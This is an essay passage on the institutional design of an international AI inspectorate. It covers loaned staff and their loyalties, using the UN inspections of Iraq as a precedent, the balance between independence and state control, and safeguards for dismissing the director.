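Governments could lend an AI inspectorate specialists that it could not otherwise afford, but the specialists might remain loyal to the governments that pay them. The UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s included many experts on loan. In 1999 the press reported that American intelligence agencies had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's government. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports seemed to confirm it. Later that year the UN replaced the commission with one that employed its inspectors directly.

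Kleine notes that governments can influence their nationals in an international organization by promising them a better job or threatening them with a worse one. An evaluator who expects to return to her ministry in two years may hesitate to embarrass it.

The inspectorate could reduce this pressure by paying lent staff itself and barring them from inspecting developers from their own country. But an American evaluator could still treat a Chinese developer too harshly, so each team should include several nationalities. Governments should also agree not to recall anyone early without giving the board a reason. If lent staff made up half of the evaluators, a government could stop much of the testing by withdrawing its staff. The inspectorate should therefore have enough permanent staff to evaluate the most dangerous models without lent staff.

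### Independence and control

Lall's case for independence is that governments that can interfere will do so for national ends. In an AI inspectorate, that might mean protecting their own companies or harming a rival's. In *Effective but Unaccountable?* (2023), he argues that an organization free from such pressure can still be accountable.

The case for state control is that inspectors can abuse their independence or do poor work. An AI inspectorate's staff would know secrets worth billions of dollars, and their mistakes could endanger people who had no part in choosing them. Governments are at least accountable to someone, although in some countries not to voters. If governments could not remove a director who ignored failed blind tests, the tests would be of little use.

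Much of the disagreement disappears if members set the rules but leave the findings to the inspectors. Members would decide in advance which models need testing, how much money the inspectorate gets and who leads it. They would review its work afterwards through audits and repeat evaluations. In between, no government could choose the evaluators or alter a report.

Dismissing the director is harder to place on either side of that line. The board could require a two-thirds vote and a public report from independent investigators, which might have protected José Bustani at the OPCW in 2002. But on a board of 30, 11 governments could keep a bad director in office, and those whose companies benefit from weak inspections might do so. A single six-year term would limit the damage. It would also mean the director never needs votes for reappointment from the countries she inspects.
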